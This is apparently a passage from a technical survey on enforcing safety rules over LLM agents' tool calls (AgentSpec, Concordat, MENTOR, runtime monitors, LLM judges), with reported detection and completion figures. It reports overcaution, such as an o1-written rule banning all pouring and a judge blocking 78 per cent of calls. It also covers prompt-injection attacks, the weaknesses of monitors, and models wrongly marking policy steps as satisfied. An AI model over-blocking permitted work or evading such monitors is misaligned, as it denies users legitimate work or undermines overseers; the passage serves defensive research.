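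### Rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, such as an attempted bank transfer, and a check, such as "the recipient is not a family member". If the check holds, the software enforces the rule, which can mean stopping the task, asking the user, carrying out a predefined step or making the language model reconsider. The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and at the end of the task.

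An AgentSpec rule resembles a guarded ASM rule. AgentSpec applies the enforcement actions of every triggered rule to the agent's planned course of action, one after another, so contradictory corrections need not produce an error. In an ASM, two rules that write conflicting values to the same output do produce an error.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and report that the rules caught more than 90 per cent of unsafe programs. In their detailed counts, the agent made 422 attempts to run a program and the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The share rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions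 of the same risk categories, so the result is weak evidence of how the rules would handle risks that nobody has described.

For a simulated household robot, the rules cut the share of hazardous tasks it completed to zero in all ten categories. Without the rules, the share was highest for breaking and dropping things, at 79 per cent. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios. One driving rule has the same weakness as the first B shield, because it takes effect when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, regardless of the vehicles' speeds.

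The enforcer took 1.42 milliseconds to load a rule and 1.11 to 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate the checks. A typical run of the code agent took 25.4 seconds, so the delay hardly matters unless a rule requires waiting for a person or another response from a language model.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. These caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.6 per cent (the share of interventions that were justified) and a recall of 71.0 per cent (the share of risky cases caught). Elsewhere they describe 95.6 per cent as the share of risky cases caught, so the robot results are hard to interpret. One of o1's mistakes was to ban all pouring, including watering a plant, when asked to prevent harmful pouring.

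### State machines and temporal rules for tool calls

*Concordat* (2026) makes the state machine explicit. Each tool is allowed only in certain states, and some transitions between states are decisions that only a person can make. This design suits an airline's rule that a customer must say yes before the agent changes a booking. In simulated airline conversations, a standard agent given this rule in its instructions broke it when run on each of two language models. The Concordat agent never broke it and completed a comparable share of tasks.

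Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, start from a written manual and have a language model translate it into linear temporal logic. For business trips, the rules for each route include:

```
no booking  until  the agent has checked the distance
always (if the distance is under 500 km, never book a flight)
eventually a booking succeeds
```

As in shield synthesis, a program turns the formulas into a game in which the environment chooses each call's result, such as a short or a long distance. The program marks unsafe calls and calls that bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks the values in each call. For example, it rejects a business-class ticket if the user has given no urgent reason.

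The third formula is a liveness property on an endless run, but an agent's run ends when it declares the task done. MENTOR can block that declaration while a booking is outstanding. In one set of tests, however, the shield let the agent finish after 25 calls even without the booking, so it could not guarantee that the booking was made.

When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call. Anand and colleagues found that agents often stall without such advice. In a task where the user wrongly asked for business class, their AgentSpec rules blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, but five runs ended with no flight booked. DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether actions comply with a policy, once blocked 50 calls in a row because it had misread the manual.

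The table shows the percentage of single runs in which Qwen3, a small open model, completed a task in line with the manual. The standard errors are 5 to 7 points.

| Domain | No guard | AgentSpec rules | DynaGuard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office operations | 62 | 71 | 34 | 80 |
| "Sneaky Sasquatch" | 48 | 54 | 47 | 78 |
| Retail | 31 | 47 | 31 | 53 |
| Airline | 46 | 51 | 37 | 75 |

With a larger model, Qwen3.6, the AgentSpec rules did slightly better than MENTOR in office operations (84 against 79 per cent) and retail (51 against 49). MENTOR's translation process produced the AgentSpec rules, so the comparison does not show how well expert-written AgentSpec rules would do. Even with MENTOR, a fifth to almost half of Qwen3's runs failed.

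Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a rule similar to the one in the four-call example. It requires approval before every risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or a message to others. They wrote the rule in first-order temporal logic and ran a monitor over recorded tool calls, without blocking any. In one recording, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, obtains confirmation and deletes the entry, and the monitor correctly reports no violation. Many other recordings contain prompt injections, instructions that an outsider plants in text the agent reads.

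The monitor flagged 71.8 per cent of the attacks in one collection and 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks in another, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs in the second. The second collection contains no approvals, so the rule flagged every risky action, wanted or not. A more specific rule for bank transfers, which flags only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data, reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs but also lowered detection from 79 to 70 per cent. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs with the agent's model, but false alarms also fell across 700 runs with many models.

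None of these systems runs an ASM, nor do the six other guards that Anand and colleagues compare with MENTOR. The four-call rule shows that an ASM can express such a policy, but none of these works measures how well Asmeta would enforce one.

### When another model judges the condition

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates two kinds of rule for an assistant that handles email and payments. "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" depends on a recorded event, which a program can check exactly. "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" depends on whether a text contains personal data, which usually takes a learned model to judge. Rules of the first kind cannot cover every unsafe case. The monitor of Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe cases in a third collection, where most of those cases, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, depend on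 the meaning of text.

As with the care robot's classifiers, when a learned judge supplies the value of a condition, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that judgement. Suppose the company's files carry no labels and a model decides which are confidential. If it misses the salary file, confidentialRead stays false, and the enforcer lets every later email through. False alarms accumulate as the agent reads more files. If the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless files, independently of one another, an agent that reads 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of entering the restricted state.

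Judges have been far from perfect in tests. Ray had 23 of them score 132 single-sentence instructions, some harmless and some from attacks. The probability that a judge gave an attack a higher score than a harmless instruction ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. One judge could be set to miss only 1 per cent of the attacks, but it then blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. The instructions lacked the context that a real tool call has.

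The same trade-off appeared when Ray ran an agent with a judge that could block its calls. Attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs without the judge and in 4 with it, but the judge blocked 78 per cent of all calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A judge based on another model blocked only 12 per cent of calls but let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Judges can also make more errors when an attacker writes some of the text they read.

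MENTOR shows that a shield with formal rules can still depend heavily on the model that labels its inputs. The shield uses a language model to turn free text, such as the result of a distance check, into one of a few fixed labels. Anand and colleagues changed only this labelling model, keeping the agent and the rules the same. In the "Sneaky Sasquatch" domain, the share of tasks that Qwen3 completed correctly in three runs out of three was 80 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and 2 per cent with Llama 3.1. Without a shield, Qwen3 completed at least a third of the tasks correctly in five runs out of five, so a shield with a poor labeller was much worse than none. In the retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference.

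Translating the manual into formal rules also depends on judgement. With Qwen3 as the agent in office operations, 64 per cent of tasks were correct in all three runs when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and 34 per cent when a Claude Sonnet model did. Anand and colleagues test the rules against example runs, but acknowledge that this does not prove the rules match the manual. *NOMOS* (2026), which also compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, warns that an enforcement layer without judgement of its own enforces faulty rules exactly as written.

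A state machine is still vulnerable to a model's mistakes if the model decides when to move between states. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model works through a graph of steps and marks each one as satisfied or not, giving its evidence. The order of the steps is fixed, but the model can open the next step by wrongly marking one as satisfied. A designer can limit the damage by having the model judge only conditions that can't be checked against records, and by sending doubtful cases to a person when a wrong decision would be irreversible.

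For some applications, almost every condition requires judgement. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adapts ideas from robot safety to conversational systems for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. One model proposes a response, and an observer model checks it against rules such as "do not escalate conflict" and can require a rewrite. The observer follows the whole conversation, because a system can drift into an unsuitable role through replies that each seem acceptable. Ramnauth and colleagues do not claim an absolute formal guarantee, because the system cannot be certain of the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into exact conditions.
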